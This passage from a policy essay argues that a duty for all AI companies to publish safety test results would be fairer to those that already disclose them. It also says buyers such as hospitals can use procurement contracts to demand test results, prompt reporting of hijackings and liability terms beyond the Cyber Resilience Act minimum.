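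Such a rule would also be fairer to companies that already publish their results. Critics can quote Anthropic's failure rates because Anthropic released them, but they have little to quote from a competitor that publishes much less. Giving every company the same duty to publish would remove the advantage of disclosing less.

Buyers can demand stronger protections now. The Cyber Resilience Act sets minimum requirements for selling a product, and its preamble confirms that public and private organisations may demand more when they buy one. A hospital could require a vendor to supply its test results, report hijackings within a day and accept liability for business losses that the directive leaves out. Large hospital groups and governments have the bargaining power to get such terms. A small clinic usually has to accept the standard contract, so it depends much more on the legal minimum.
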